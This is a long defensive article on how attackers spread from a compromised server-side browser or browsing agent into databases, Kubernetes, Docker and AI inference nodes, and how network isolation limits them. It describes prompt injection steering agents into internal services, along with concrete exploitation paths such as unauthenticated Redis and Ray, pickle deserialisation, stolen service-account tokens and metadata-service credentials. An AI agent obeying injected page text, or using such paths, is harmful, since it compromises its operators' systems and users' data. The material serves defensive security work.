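# Lateral Movement from a Compromised Browser into Databases, Clusters and Model-Serving Nodes, and Network Isolation as a Defence

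## Browsers, shared network segments and lateral movement

Lateral movement is an attacker's progress from the first machine they compromise to other machines inside the same organisation. It can start from a web browser that runs on a company's servers. Such a browser loads pages from the open web, and it often runs on the same internal network as databases, cluster management software and the machines that serve AI models. Network isolation puts filters between the browser and those systems, so an attacker who takes over the browser can connect to few of them or none.

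### Why companies run browsers on servers

Most browsers on servers are headless, meaning they have no visible window and software controls them. Chrome for Developers' *Headless Chrome shell* recommends them for testing real web pages, turning pages into PDFs and inspecting how an address renders. Many modern pages are nearly empty until their scripts run, and simpler download tools don't run scripts. *Server-Side Browsers* (Musch, Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) links the spread of browsers on servers to this shift towards pages that depend on scripts. Search engines need a real browser to index such pages, and messengers and social networks use one to create link previews. Security services use one to scan suspicious addresses, because malicious sites often show harmless content to visitors that look automated.

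Browsing agents, a newer use of browsers, are AI systems that read web pages and act on them. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes their work as a loop in which the agent observes the page, reasons about the next step, clicks or types, and then receives the page's new state. The browser may be headless here too. According to *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), Microsoft's Playwright MCP gives a language model a headless browser and a structured list of the page's buttons, fields and labels.

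A browser's job often requires it to run on the same network as internal services. Grafana, a program for monitoring dashboards, uses a separate Chromium service to turn dashboards into images. The example in Grafana's *Set up image rendering* puts both programs on one container network because the browser has to load the dashboard from Grafana. Agents also need access to internal systems. AWS (2025) announced in September that customers could connect AgentCore Browser, its hosted browser for agents, to private databases and internal APIs. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains that a browser connected this way cannot reach the internet by default, so the customer adds a NAT gateway, which passes outbound connections to the web. The browser then has routes to both the public web and private systems, and the customer's firewall rules, which AWS calls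 security groups, determine which private systems it can contact.

In other cases nobody chooses the arrangement. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a cluster of machines. A container is a set of processes that has its own files and its own view of the system but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel with other containers. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which holds one or more containers that share a network address, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*. Under the basic network model described in Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, all pods in a cluster can communicate with one another, even across machines, unless someone has deliberately segmented the network. A new cluster's pods therefore start in one network segment, meaning a set of machines that can open connections to one another without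 passing a filter. Adding a browser to that segment takes one more pod and a short configuration file, like the one in Agent Sandbox's *Playwright Sandbox Example*.

In *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (2026), published by Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, Li and Wang consider network placement one of the main risks of server-side browsers. A personal computer is usually separate from a company's production systems, but a server-side browser may share a cluster or network segment with databases, task schedulers, internal APIs and inference nodes, which run AI models. It also tends to serve several users and products at once from a long-lived container, so one hostile page can disrupt other people's tasks. Li and Wang do not report how many companies arrange their networks this way.

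### Three degrees of browser compromise

A browser is compromised whenever an attacker controls what it does. Compromise comes in three degrees, which differ greatly in what the attacker gains.

In the mildest degree of compromise, the attacker only runs JavaScript in a page. The script can make the browser send web requests to internal addresses that the attacker cannot reach from outside. The same-origin policy, which all major browsers enforce, normally stops the script from reading another site's reply, but the request may still arrive and change something. The script is also limited to the protocols that browsers offer to web pages, so it cannot open an ordinary session with a PostgreSQL database. These limits matter less when the browser belongs to a service that returns its results to the requester. For example, a screenshot service that follows a redirect to an internal page will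 return a picture of that page. Musch and colleagues classify attacks that make a server fetch internal addresses as server-side request forgery, separate from attacks on the browser software itself.

An attacker can do more by steering a browser agent. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text on a page and the model treats it as an instruction, so no script or software flaw is needed. The agent can then open and read internal pages, fill in forms and press buttons, using whatever logins and tools its operator gave it. Vardanyan notes that the same-origin policy offers little protection because an agent can act across sites on its user's behalf.

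Mudryi and colleagues examined the code of Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, and found that it placed page text at the end of the model's prompt, where models tend to give it extra weight. Its only built-in restriction was a list of permitted domains, but the check incorrectly parsed addresses with login details before the host name. An address could therefore pass as a permitted site while the browser went to an internal service. The researchers rated the flaw (CVE-2025-47241) critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

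Prompt injection does not always work. Mudryi and colleagues cite tests on an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, in which a detector cut the attack success rate from about 25% to about 8%. But an attacker who controls a web page can try again on the next visit. Vardanyan concludes from a year of running a production agent that code has to set the safety limits because the model's judgement cannot. A network filter is one such limit, since it blocks a connection regardless of the model's output.

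The most serious degree of compromise is code execution, in which the attacker's own program runs in the browser process or its container. This requires a flaw in the browser. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, handles page content in sandboxed processes with restricted access to files and the operating system. The attacker needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, but if Chromium runs without it, the first flaw is enough to take over the container. The attacker can then open any kind of connection, scan the network, and read environment variables and credential files. Taking control of the whole host normally requires another step, through a kernel flaw or a careless container setting.

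Server-side browsers often run without a sandbox. Chrome fails to start in a container that lacks the right permissions, and Li and Wang saw many teams respond by turning the sandbox off. The official container image of Playwright, a browser automation tool, runs browsers as root by default, which also disables the sandbox. Playwright's *Docker* page advises against visiting untrusted websites with that image, and recommends a separate user and a system-call filter for crawling. The page for the later version 1.57 repeats the default and the warning.

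Old browser versions make code execution easier. Musch and colleagues got servers to visit a page they controlled and inferred each browser's version from the features it supported. Of the 254 sites they found using a server-side browser, over 60% ran a version with publicly available exploits. They did not run any exploits, so the study doesn't show how many of these sites an attacker could have taken over. The figure is also at least four years old. Li and Wang's more recent tests achieved code execution outside the sandbox in several products, including AI search services. The affected products together serve over a billion users.

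An attacker does not have to go through the degrees in order. In one test, Li and Wang ran code inside a screenshot service's browser and found signs that its sandbox was on. They then used the browser as a relay, which was enough to reach the cloud's metadata service through request forgery. This service is an address inside the provider's network that can hand out a machine's cloud credentials.

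### Reachability and authorisation

ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacker techniques, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to "enter and control remote systems on a network". NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes lateral movement as among the most common things attackers do once inside a network.

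A direct move from the browser to another machine requires both reachability and authorisation. Reachability means that the browser's machine can open a connection to the target. Authorisation means that the target service will carry out the request, given the password, certificate or token sent with it. A reachable database may still reject everyone who lacks a password, but anyone who can reach a cache that requires no password effectively controls it. A stolen database password is useless from the browser pod if the pod cannot connect to the database.

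MITRE's catalogue lists several ways to pass or bypass the authorisation check. An attacker can log in with a valid account, present a stolen token, or exploit a flaw in the service so that the check never runs. Each method needs a connection to the service. The main attraction of network isolation is that closing the path blocks all of them, including unknown exploits, and the defender does not need to know which one the attacker is using.

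Isolation cannot block the connections that the browser needs to do its work, and an attacker can use those. Cloud credentials taken from a metadata service often work from the attacker's own computer, through the cloud provider's public interface, with no further traffic from the browser. In a technique MITRE calls tainting shared content, the attacker plants something in shared storage and waits for another system to open it. A compromised browser can similarly return falsified page content to an AI model over a connection that the operator meant to allow. Li and Wang warn that such content can steer the model's later decisions.

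### A reference deployment

Take an imaginary company whose AI assistant answers questions by searching the web. Its system has eight components, all in one network segment. An attacker would want something different from each:

- The browser pod is the foothold, and its session cookies, environment variables and service account token (the credential a pod presents to Kubernetes) are the first things worth stealing.
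- The agent orchestrator hands out tasks and passes page content to the model, so controlling it would mean controlling every agent and every tool the agents can use.
- The PostgreSQL database holds customer records and past conversations, which an attacker would want to copy or alter.
- The cache keeps login sessions and queued tasks in memory, and an attacker could take over the sessions or add tasks to the queue.
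- The Kubernetes API server handles every change to the cluster, so an attacker with enough permissions there could read stored passwords and start pods of their own.
- The Docker host runs containers outside the cluster, and an attacker who can send commands to its Docker daemon, which normally runs as root, can usually take over the machine.
- The model gateway forwards requests to AI models, and it would give an attacker the company's API keys and a view of the prompts passing through.
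- The inference node runs a model on its GPUs, which makes it a source of model weights, users' prompts and expensive computing time.

The browser pod can connect to all seven of the others, so authorisation is the only obstacle at each. It needs almost none of these connections. If the orchestrator opens the connection to the browser and receives the answers over it, the browser does not need to open connections to any internal service except DNS. Grafana's image renderer and an agent that works on internal web applications are harder to isolate, because their browsers do need to reach particular internal destinations.

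### Zones, network policies and VPCs

A zone is a group of machines with the same level of trust, and traffic between it and other zones is filtered. In the reference deployment, the browser would have its own zone. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, recommends microsegmentation, which divides resources into smaller isolated groups to limit lateral movement.

A network policy is a Kubernetes rule stating which pods may connect to which destinations. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a connection between two pods succeeds only if the rules on both the sending and receiving pods allow it, and that a pod without any rules allows everything. Operators can reverse this with default deny, a setting that blocks every connection they have not allowed. The rules take effect only if the cluster's network plugin enforces them. They apply to whole pods, so they don't block traffic between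 a browser and a helper container in the same pod.

A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network inside a public cloud, with its own addresses, routes and filters. AWS's *What is Amazon VPC?* calls it "logically isolated". Browsers in a separate VPC have no private route to the company's other VPCs until someone creates one.

Li and Wang recommend letting the browser reach the internet but nothing internal, and having operators confirm this by trying to contact the metadata service, databases and internal APIs from inside the browser container. Their published results concern SEChrome, their tool for restricting what a browser process may do on its machine, which blocked all the exploits they tried against old Chrome versions. They do not report a test of network isolation.

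### Kinds of evidence about isolation

Several kinds of evidence bear on the separate question of whether isolation works in practice. Vendors' documentation shows what a component accepts by default, although operators may have changed the settings. Demonstrations such as AutoJack, an attack that begins with a web page, prove that a path exists in at least one configuration but don't show how common that configuration is. Design analysis uses a filter's rules to work out which of those paths it would close, assuming the filter works as documented. Models and controlled tests let researchers compare an attacker's progress with and without segmentation, but in networks simpler than most real ones. Measurements of deployed clusters show how often operators isolate anything at all. Intrusion reports, including those on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,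 record what real attackers did, but where a filter was missing, researchers can only infer what it would probably have done.

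## What default settings expose in databases and model-serving nodes

How far an attacker can get from the browser pod in the reference deployment depends on what the services it can reach accept from unauthenticated clients. Vendors' documentation and security advisories describe the software as shipped, and often the kind of network its developers expected, but not what operators run. Some operators tighten the defaults, some loosen them, and others rent a managed database whose provider has already chosen the settings.

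### Databases and caches

PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication* gives the server's default listening address as localhost, on port 5432, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A separate file lists which users may connect from which addresses and how they must identify themselves. The tool that creates this file uses the "trust" method for local users by default, which PostgreSQL's *initdb* attributes to "ease of installation". Under trust, the server accepts whatever user name the client gives, without a password.

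In Kubernetes, a browser running as a helper container in a PostgreSQL server's pod counts as a local client. With the defaults above, it can log in without a password, and no network policy can filter that connection.

To let other machines connect to PostgreSQL, the operator has to widen the listening address and add a line to the access file that names an authentication method for the new clients. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the trust method, which requires no password, is suitable for network connections only if the operator trusts every user on every machine that the line admits. A network segment with a browser that loads untrusted pages does not meet that condition. Container images often write the line in advance. The image that openSUSE documents requires a password from every address by default, but setting one environment variable to trust lets anyone connect without one.

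A password also doesn't prevent disruption. PostgreSQL typically allows 100 connections at once and gives each client a minute to finish logging in. An attacker who can reach the port could keep opening connections without logging in, which could prevent the application from connecting.

MongoDB, a database that stores records as documents instead of rows in tables, also listens only on localhost by default. However, its access control is off by default, which lets any user open any database and perform any action, according to MongoDB's configuration reference. Widening the listening address does not turn on access control, so an operator who changes only the address gives full access to anyone who can reach port 27017.

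Production servers normally need to accept connections from other machines. MongoDB's *Run-time Database Configuration for Self-Managed Deployments* tells operators to listen on addresses that their application servers can reach, but only where the network provides protection. Its example configuration also enables access control. MongoDB's security checklist also calls for authentication and a trusted network, with a firewall that admits only trusted clients.

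Redis, which keeps data in memory and often serves as a cache, is meant for "trusted clients inside trusted environments", according to its security documentation. A default installation has no password. Version 3.2.0 added a protected mode, in which a server with the default configuration and no password answers only programs on its own machine and sends everyone else an error message. Operators can turn this mode off, and the official Redis image on Docker Hub ships with it off so that other containers can connect. A Redis container started from that image without a password will therefore accept commands from any pod that can reach it.

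Redis describes its password as an optional second barrier in case the firewall fails. A short password gives weak protection because the server answers fast enough for an attacker to try many guesses per second. Clients also send the password over the network in plain text unless the operator turns on encryption.

An attacker who gets into Redis can delete the entire data set with one command, and may also be able to take over the Redis process. A client allowed to change the server's configuration can choose the folder and file name under which Redis saves its data, and so write files where the operator never intended. Redis's developers acknowledge that this can let the client run code as the Redis user. In the reference deployment, the attacker would then control a second container, along with its credentials and network connections.

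An ordinary session with any of these three databases requires code execution in the browser's container, because each database uses its own protocol.

### Getting in when the database requires a password

An attacker on the browser's machine may find the database password there. Operators commonly pass passwords to containers as environment variables, which an attacker running code as the same user can usually read. A browser doesn't need a database password, but it may have one if it runs inside the application's container or if the team gives every service the same settings. Separating the browser from the application removes this risk more directly than a network filter does, although a filter would still stop the attacker from using the password from the browser pod.

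The attacker may also not need a password if the server has a flaw in code that runs before login. MongoDB (2025) reported that its security engineers identified such a flaw, CVE-2025-14847, on December 12, 2025. InfoQ's *MongoBleed Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Read Data from MongoDB's Heap Memory* (2026) explains that the server mishandled compressed network messages and could leak leftover contents of its memory to a client that had not logged in. That memory might hold passwords or tokens. The flaw affected how the server handled zlib, a compression method that MongoDB enables by default.

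The flaw affected MongoDB versions 3.6 to 8.2, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MongoDB security advisory (AV25-862)* (2025). On December 29, two weeks after MongoDB published its advisory, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Strong passwords did not stop this attack until operators installed the update. A filter between the browser and port 27017 would have stopped attacks coming from the browser.

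### Model servers

Model servers usually accept ordinary web requests, so an attacker may not need code execution to use them. A browsing agent steered by an attacker could open a model server's address like any other page. A script on a web page might also be able to send a request, although the same-origin policy would normally hide the reply from it.

Ollama, a popular program for running models on one machine, has defaults like MongoDB's. It listens on localhost, port 11434, and its local interface has no login. Its official container image listens on all of the container's addresses, so other pods can reach it unless a filter blocks them. Anyone who can connect can run or delete the installed models. Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's program for serving many kinds of models, also has no login by default, and NVIDIA recommends placing it behind a proxy or gateway that checks who is calling.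 vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can require a key for requests to the model, but the operator has to set one.

Larger models bring a further set of open ports. When a model is too big or too busy for one machine, vLLM can spread the work across several, which then exchange data constantly. vLLM's *Security* describes all communication between these machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put them on an isolated network. The warning covers several kinds of traffic:

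- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculations within each layer of the model and have to combine their partial results.
- In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds different layers and passes its output to the next.
- In data parallelism, several copies of the model run side by side and coordinate their work.
- In KV cache transfer, one machine sends another the intermediate results for the text that the model has already processed. This lets one machine read the prompt while another writes the answer.

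Speed is the main reason these channels have no login. GPUs may have to exchange results many times for each word of an answer, and any delay adds up. vLLM relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, for much of this traffic. According to PyTorch's security policy, its distributed features perform no authorisation and send messages unencrypted for performance reasons, and are for internal networks only. A login would also require the operator to give every machine a secret and keep the secrets consistent. Developers could reasonably see little benefit in that when a cluster runs only one team's code on a private network, but that assumption no longer holds once a browser joins the network.

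Operators cannot always restrict these channels through vLLM's own settings. The KV cache transfer options include an address for the traffic, which is localhost by default. With one transfer method, an underlying PyTorch component ignored this address and listened on every network interface, so the port was open to the whole segment even when the configuration appeared to restrict access. vLLM's developers fixed this in 2025. Before the fix, a firewall outside the program would have blocked these connections.

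### From an open port to code execution

An open port is most dangerous when the program behind it performs unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation turns received bytes back into program objects. Formats such as JSON carry only data, like text, numbers and lists, but Python's pickle format carries instructions for rebuilding an object. These can include a call to almost any function available on the receiving machine, with inputs chosen by the sender. Python follows the instructions while it reads the message, so an attacker's function runs before the program can inspect the finished object and reject it.

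Developers use pickle because it can send complicated Python objects with a single line of code. It is safe as long as every possible sender is trustworthy. If a service unpickles data from an unauthenticated port, any machine that can connect to that port can run code on the service's host.

In November 2025 the security company Oligo gave the name ShadowMQ to a series of such flaws in AI software. The affected programs used the messaging library ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Oligo found the same pattern in Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and other projects, and traced its spread to developers copying code between projects. An operator who switched model servers could therefore still have the same weakness.

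OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10, but it affects only an older engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when the model runs across several hosts. In that setup, the secondary machines connect to the primary machine and unpickle what it sends. An attacker in the browser pod would first have to take over the primary machine or redirect its traffic, and could then use the flaw to spread to the secondary machines. vLLM's maintainers decided against a fix because it would require extensive changes to an engine that few people still used in this way. They advised those who did to use a secure network, so isolation is the main protection for those users.

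In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of three vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's Triton. As with MongoDB's flaw, an attacker needed only a connection to an unpatched server and did not have to log in. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory. The attacker could then give that name to a public Triton feature for sharing memory, which failed to check whether the area was private. This let the attacker read and alter the server's internal data, and from there run code. NVIDIA released a fix the same month.

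### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is a framework that distributes Python programs across a cluster, and companies use it to train and serve models. It is designed to run code sent from other machines, so an attacker who can submit a job can run code without exploiting a flaw. According to Ray's security documentation, Ray is meant to run trusted code in "a safe network environment", and operators must enforce isolation outside the cluster. Ray can encrypt some of its traffic, but according to the same documentation, encryption does not replace network isolation.

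Attackers have exploited clusters where this isolation was missing. In March 2024 Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers submitted jobs to Ray clusters on the open internet, stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability, because the documentation already required a controlled network. The two companies agreed on how the software behaved but disagreed about who was responsible for preventing the attack. That disagreement makes little practical difference to an operator whose browser shares a network segment with Ray.

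In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign and Anyscale's Emre Saglam announced token authentication for Ray. Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that, until then, anyone with network access to Ray's dashboard could interact with the cluster. The new feature requires clients to present a token, but Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default mode, so upgrading alone does not restrict access. If operators turn the feature on, the whole cluster uses a single fixed token, so a program that steals it from one machine can use it against the rest.

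Some platforms now provide network isolation. Red Hat describes network controls in OpenShift AI 3.0 that protect Ray clusters by default, so an operator on that platform starts from a safer position than Ray's own documentation suggests.

### What an attacker gains at an inference node

An attacker who can only send requests to a model gets free computing time and can slow the service for everyone else. An attacker who can run code on the node gains much more, because the serving program has to read the model's weights, and anyone who controls that program can copy them. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so they are slow to transfer, and a limit on outbound connections (egress) may block or expose the theft.

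Users' prompts are much smaller and easier to take. Both the prompts and the model's answers pass through the serving program's memory in readable form. vLLM and similar programs process requests from many users at once to use GPUs efficiently. If several customers share a node, an attacker inside the serving program can read all of their requests, because nothing there separates one customer's data from another's. The attacker can also change the answers. When those answers direct an agent, the attacker gains influence over every tool the agent can use.

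The node may also hold credentials for the storage it downloads models from. Its GPUs are valuable to attackers, who can mine cryptocurrency on them or resell access to the models.

### Model gateways

A model gateway needs an API key for each AI provider the company pays, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and it usually needs a database to record which teams may use which models. One program therefore holds many of the company's most useful credentials.

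LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, uses a master key as the administrator's password, and setting that key also turns authentication on. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key treated every request as the administrator's, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). In an internet scan, Wiz also found gateways that still used the example key from the setup guide. Someone with administrator access can read the stored provider keys, watch prompts and replies, and connect to internal tools through the gateway.

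An attacker can also use the gateway to bypass a network filter. An administrator can create a route that forwards requests to any address, and LiteLLM does not check whether that address is internal. Wiz used such a route to make a test gateway contact the cloud's metadata service and return the gateway's cloud credentials. A stricter version of the metadata service, which requires special headers, did not prevent this because LiteLLM can forward those headers. If a company blocks its browser from the metadata service but lets it reach the gateway, a weak master key would let an attacker in the browser get around the block. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using this method in a real attack.

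Wiz and LiteLLM's maintainers disagree about how serious these problems are. Wiz also found a flaw, CVE-2026-59821, that let an administrator run code as root inside the gateway's container. The maintainers rated it 2.1 out of 10 because it requires a highly privileged account. That rating is reasonable for a gateway with a secret master key, but it understates the danger on a gateway with no key or the example key, where anyone who can connect has the required privileges.

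In August, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers came from the internet, not through a browser. Microsoft assessed with high confidence that they exploited the gateway's exposed interface, probably by combining two flaws. One, CVE-2026-42271, allowed a logged-in user to run commands through a testing feature. The other, CVE-2026-48710, was in a web framework that LiteLLM uses and could let an attacker skip the login. A compromised browser that can reach the interface could try the same exploits from inside the network.

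The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables. They collected provider keys, the master key, passwords and the connection string for the gateway's PostgreSQL database, and sent these to their own servers. They then installed further software, looked for competing cryptocurrency miners and prepared the machine for mining. Later they used the connection string to log in to the database and copy model settings and the virtual keys that LiteLLM issues to its users. They also added an SSH key so they could return.

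The database's password requirement did not stop the attackers, because they had the password. A filter between the gateway and its database would not have stopped them either, since the gateway needs that connection. Microsoft recommends limiting the gateway's database permissions and keeping provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of environment variables. It also recommends blocking outgoing traffic by default, except to the providers and services that the gateway uses. The attackers' program tried three different tools for sending data out, in case one failed, but a filter that blocked the destination would have stopped all three.

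Attackers can also obtain a gateway's credentials without connecting to it. In October 2026 someone distributed a malicious version of LiteLLM using a key that its developers had accidentally published. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A filter on incoming connections does not stop software that the operator installs, though an egress filter might have kept the stolen credentials from leaving.

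Other AI software holds similar secrets. Microsoft's August account also describes how attackers broke into RAGFlow, a program that lets models search a company's documents, and altered it to copy each new provider key that users entered. In a third case, they broke into Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, and found that its container had access to the host's Docker socket, the local endpoint for controlling Docker. They used the socket to read the environment variables of other containers on the machine, looking for cloud keys and database passwords.

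## What default settings expose in Kubernetes and Docker

An attacker who takes over a database gets its data, but one who takes over the Kubernetes API server or the Docker daemon can do more harm by starting new workloads. The attacker can choose which program each workload runs, what files it can open and which passwords it receives. By default, any node may run any pod, according to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*. In the reference deployment, an attacker with enough permissions at the API server could start a pod on the inference node, give it the PostgreSQL password and log in to the database from there.

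The new pod may also escape the network rules the operator wrote for the browser. Operators usually apply a network policy to pods with certain labels, and an attacker who creates a pod can choose its labels. A filter around the browser therefore works only if the browser cannot create workloads.

### From the browser pod to the API server

A pod normally starts with everything it needs to contact the API server. Kubernetes puts the server's address in each container's environment variables and also publishes it under a fixed internal name. It places a service account token in a file at the same path in every container, according to Kubernetes' guide to using the API from a pod. A second file contains the name of the pod's namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster. These defaults are useful to programs that manage other programs, but rarely to a browser.

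An attacker usually needs code execution in the browser's container to read the token. A script on a web page cannot open local files, and a steered agent can open them only if its browser or tools allow it.

When a request arrives with a token, the API server identifies the service account and checks what that account may do. Most clusters use role-based access control for this. A role lists permitted actions on particular kinds of object, such as reading or creating pods. A binding gives the role to an account or a group of accounts, in one namespace or across the cluster. Roles can only add permissions, so the browser has every permission granted by any binding that covers its account. An operator who checks only the bindings that name the browser's account could miss one that covers every account in the namespace.

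### One address, two outcomes

By default, service accounts outside kube-system, the namespace for the cluster's own components, have no bindings of their own, according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*. If the browser pod uses such an account, an attacker who steals its token can find out which API versions the server supports, read some basic information about the account and the cluster, and check what the token allows. The token allows almost nothing else, so the attacker cannot use it to list pods, read passwords or start a program.

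Suppose the company's orchestrator starts a new browser pod for each task, so it needs permission to create pods. To save time, the team gives Kubernetes' built-in "edit" role to the namespace's default service account. Every pod in the namespace uses that account unless its configuration names another, so the browser pods get the role too.

The API server's address and the browser's route to it haven't changed, but the attacker can now read all the namespace's Secrets, where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. The attacker can also start pods under any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's permissions, which may be wider than those the attacker already has. If the namespace allows privileged pods, which have few of the usual restrictions, the attacker may also be able to take over the node.

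A role narrower than "edit" can be almost as dangerous. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that permission to create pods also gives access to the namespace's Secrets, because a new pod can mount them. Permission to list Secrets reveals their contents, even without permission to read each one. An account that cannot create pods directly may still be able to create a deployment, an object that makes Kubernetes create them.

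The built-in "view" role excludes Secrets for this reason, but it lets an account read most other objects, including pod configurations, which Red Hat warns often contain passwords too.

The surest permission change is to give the browser its own service account with no bindings and to turn off automatic mounting of the token. The attacker then finds no Kubernetes credential in the pod. In the example above, the orchestrator would use a separate account that keeps the permission to create pods.

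A network rule that blocks the browser from reaching the API server stops an attacker in the pod from exploiting a flaw in the server or using any permissions the operator has given to unauthenticated users. It protects less against a stolen token. The browser needs internet access, so the attacker can usually send the token to their own computer and use it there if the API server also accepts connections from the internet.

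Kubernetes revokes a pod's credentials 60 seconds after its scheduled deletion time, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. A browser pod that lasts for one task therefore gives an attacker less time to use stolen credentials than the long-lived shared containers that Li and Wang describe.

### The kubelet

Every node runs a kubelet, an agent that starts and stops containers on that machine. The kubelet has its own API, typically on port 10250. A client with full access to this API can read the logs of the node's pods and run commands in any of their containers.

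By default, the kubelet treats requests without credentials as anonymous and authorises every request, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*. If an operator leaves both settings unchanged, an attacker in the browser pod needs only a connection to port 10250 to use the kubelet's API. Kubernetes' guide to ways around the API server says that most Kubernetes providers change these defaults so that the kubelet checks each caller. The risk is therefore greatest in clusters that operators configure themselves.

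Those checks had a gap that many operators did not expect. Monitoring tools often have a broad permission called nodes/proxy, in a form that appears read-only. In early 2026 the security researcher Helton showed that this form let an attacker run commands in any pod on any node whose kubelet they could reach.

The problem comes from how the kubelet chooses which permission to check. Interactive commands can use a WebSocket, a two-way connection that always opens with a GET request, which normally only reads data. The kubelet checked for read permission when the connection opened and did not check again before running the command. When Helton sent the same kind of command as a POST request, which normally changes something, the kubelet refused it.

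Helton found 69 Helm charts, which are packages for installing software on Kubernetes, that mention the permission. Some include it only if the operator turns on a feature. Kubernetes' developers closed the report because they considered the behaviour intended, although their documentation now warns that the permission is not read-only.

Kubernetes 1.36 makes a set of narrower kubelet permissions standard, so a monitoring tool can do its usual work without the broader nodes/proxy permission (Kubernetes, April 2026). Kubernetes still supports nodes/proxy to avoid breaking existing tools, and upgrading the cluster does not remove it from accounts that already have it.

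A browser's token is unlikely to carry the nodes/proxy permission. An attacker might instead escape from the browser's container to its node and take the token of a monitoring agent running there. That token could give access to the other nodes' kubelets. Replacing nodes/proxy with narrower permissions would close this path.

A network rule that admits only the API server and approved monitoring tools to port 10250 would also block it, provided the monitoring agents don't need to contact other nodes. The rule would have to be enforced on the target nodes or in the cloud network, because an attacker who controls the browser's node can change the rules there. It makes sense to use both measures because this attack is hard to detect afterwards. Kubernetes' audit log records the permission check but not a command sent directly to the kubelet.

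An attacker can also bypass the API server by connecting directly to etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores the cluster's state. Any client certificate that etcd trusts usually gives full access to its data. Only the API server and backup tools need to connect, so an operator can block port 2379 for all other machines with little disruption. The operator still needs to protect the certificates' private keys, because an attacker could use a stolen key from a machine that is allowed to connect.

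### The metadata service

The cloud's metadata service can give an attacker access to resources outside the cluster. Pods can reach it by default and may be able to obtain their node's cloud credentials from it. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* notes that this includes pods on the hosted Kubernetes services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The service may also hold the credentials a kubelet uses to join the cluster, which would give the attacker a way back to the API server.

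These credentials belong to the node, so their permissions don't depend on the pod's role in Kubernetes. A browser pod with a harmless service account, or with no token, can still obtain them. If the node's cloud role can read a storage bucket of customer files, an attacker with these credentials can read it too.

IMDSv2, the newer version of AWS's instance metadata service, requires a client to send a PUT request for a session token before reading any metadata. This blocks some milder attacks, because many request-forgery flaws allow only GET requests. Taylor (2025), in *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods*, points out that it does not stop an attacker with code execution, who can send a PUT request from the container. Taylor adds that Oracle's cloud has no equivalent of IMDSv2.

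A network policy can block the browser pod from reaching the cloud metadata address, but if the policy otherwise allows every address, the operator has to exclude this one explicitly. Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* also mentions an AWS limit on how many network hops the metadata service's reply may travel. With the lowest limit, the reply carrying the session token reaches the node but normally not a container with its own network address. A pod that shares the node's network can still receive it.

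For pods that need cloud access, AWS and other providers can attach a cloud role to a single Kubernetes service account, so each program gets only the permissions it needs. The node still has its own credentials, so the operator also has to block pods from reaching the metadata address and reduce the permissions of the node's role. The block protects against a compromised pod, and the reduced permissions limit the damage if the attacker escapes to the node, where the pod's network policy no longer applies.

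### IngressNightmare

In March 2025 Kubernetes' developers fixed a set of flaws, known as IngressNightmare, that could let an attacker take over a cluster without a token. Researchers at Wiz had found them in ingress-nginx, a program that routes outside web traffic to the right pods. Over 40% of clusters used it, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025).

Users describe the routes they want in Ingress objects, and ingress-nginx translates these into settings for the nginx web server. The admission controller checks new Ingress objects before the cluster accepts them. Several of the flaws let an attacker insert their own nginx settings through a malicious Ingress object. On their own, these flaws were useful only to someone with permission to create Ingress objects, which few accounts should have.

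CVE-2025-1974 removed that requirement. Anyone who could connect to the admission controller over the pod network could send it a malicious configuration, without credentials, and exploit the other flaws. Ingress-nginx can read every Secret in the cluster by default, so an attacker who controls it can often take over the rest of the cluster. Kubernetes' developers rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. They also warned that the pod network is often open to every workload in a company's VPC, or even to everyone on its corporate network. A compromised browser on a separate virtual machine could therefore have been used to attack the controller.

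Versions 1.12.1 and 1.11.5 of ingress-nginx fixed the flaws, and operators who could not update at once could turn off the admission controller. The vendor Fidelis Security also recommended using network policies to block untrusted namespaces from reaching it. This should cause little disruption, since normally only the API server needs to send it objects for checking, and it would have protected a cluster even before the flaws were known. Restricting which Secrets ingress-nginx can read would have reduced what an attacker gained, though it would not have kept them out. Changing the browser's own permissions would not have helped.

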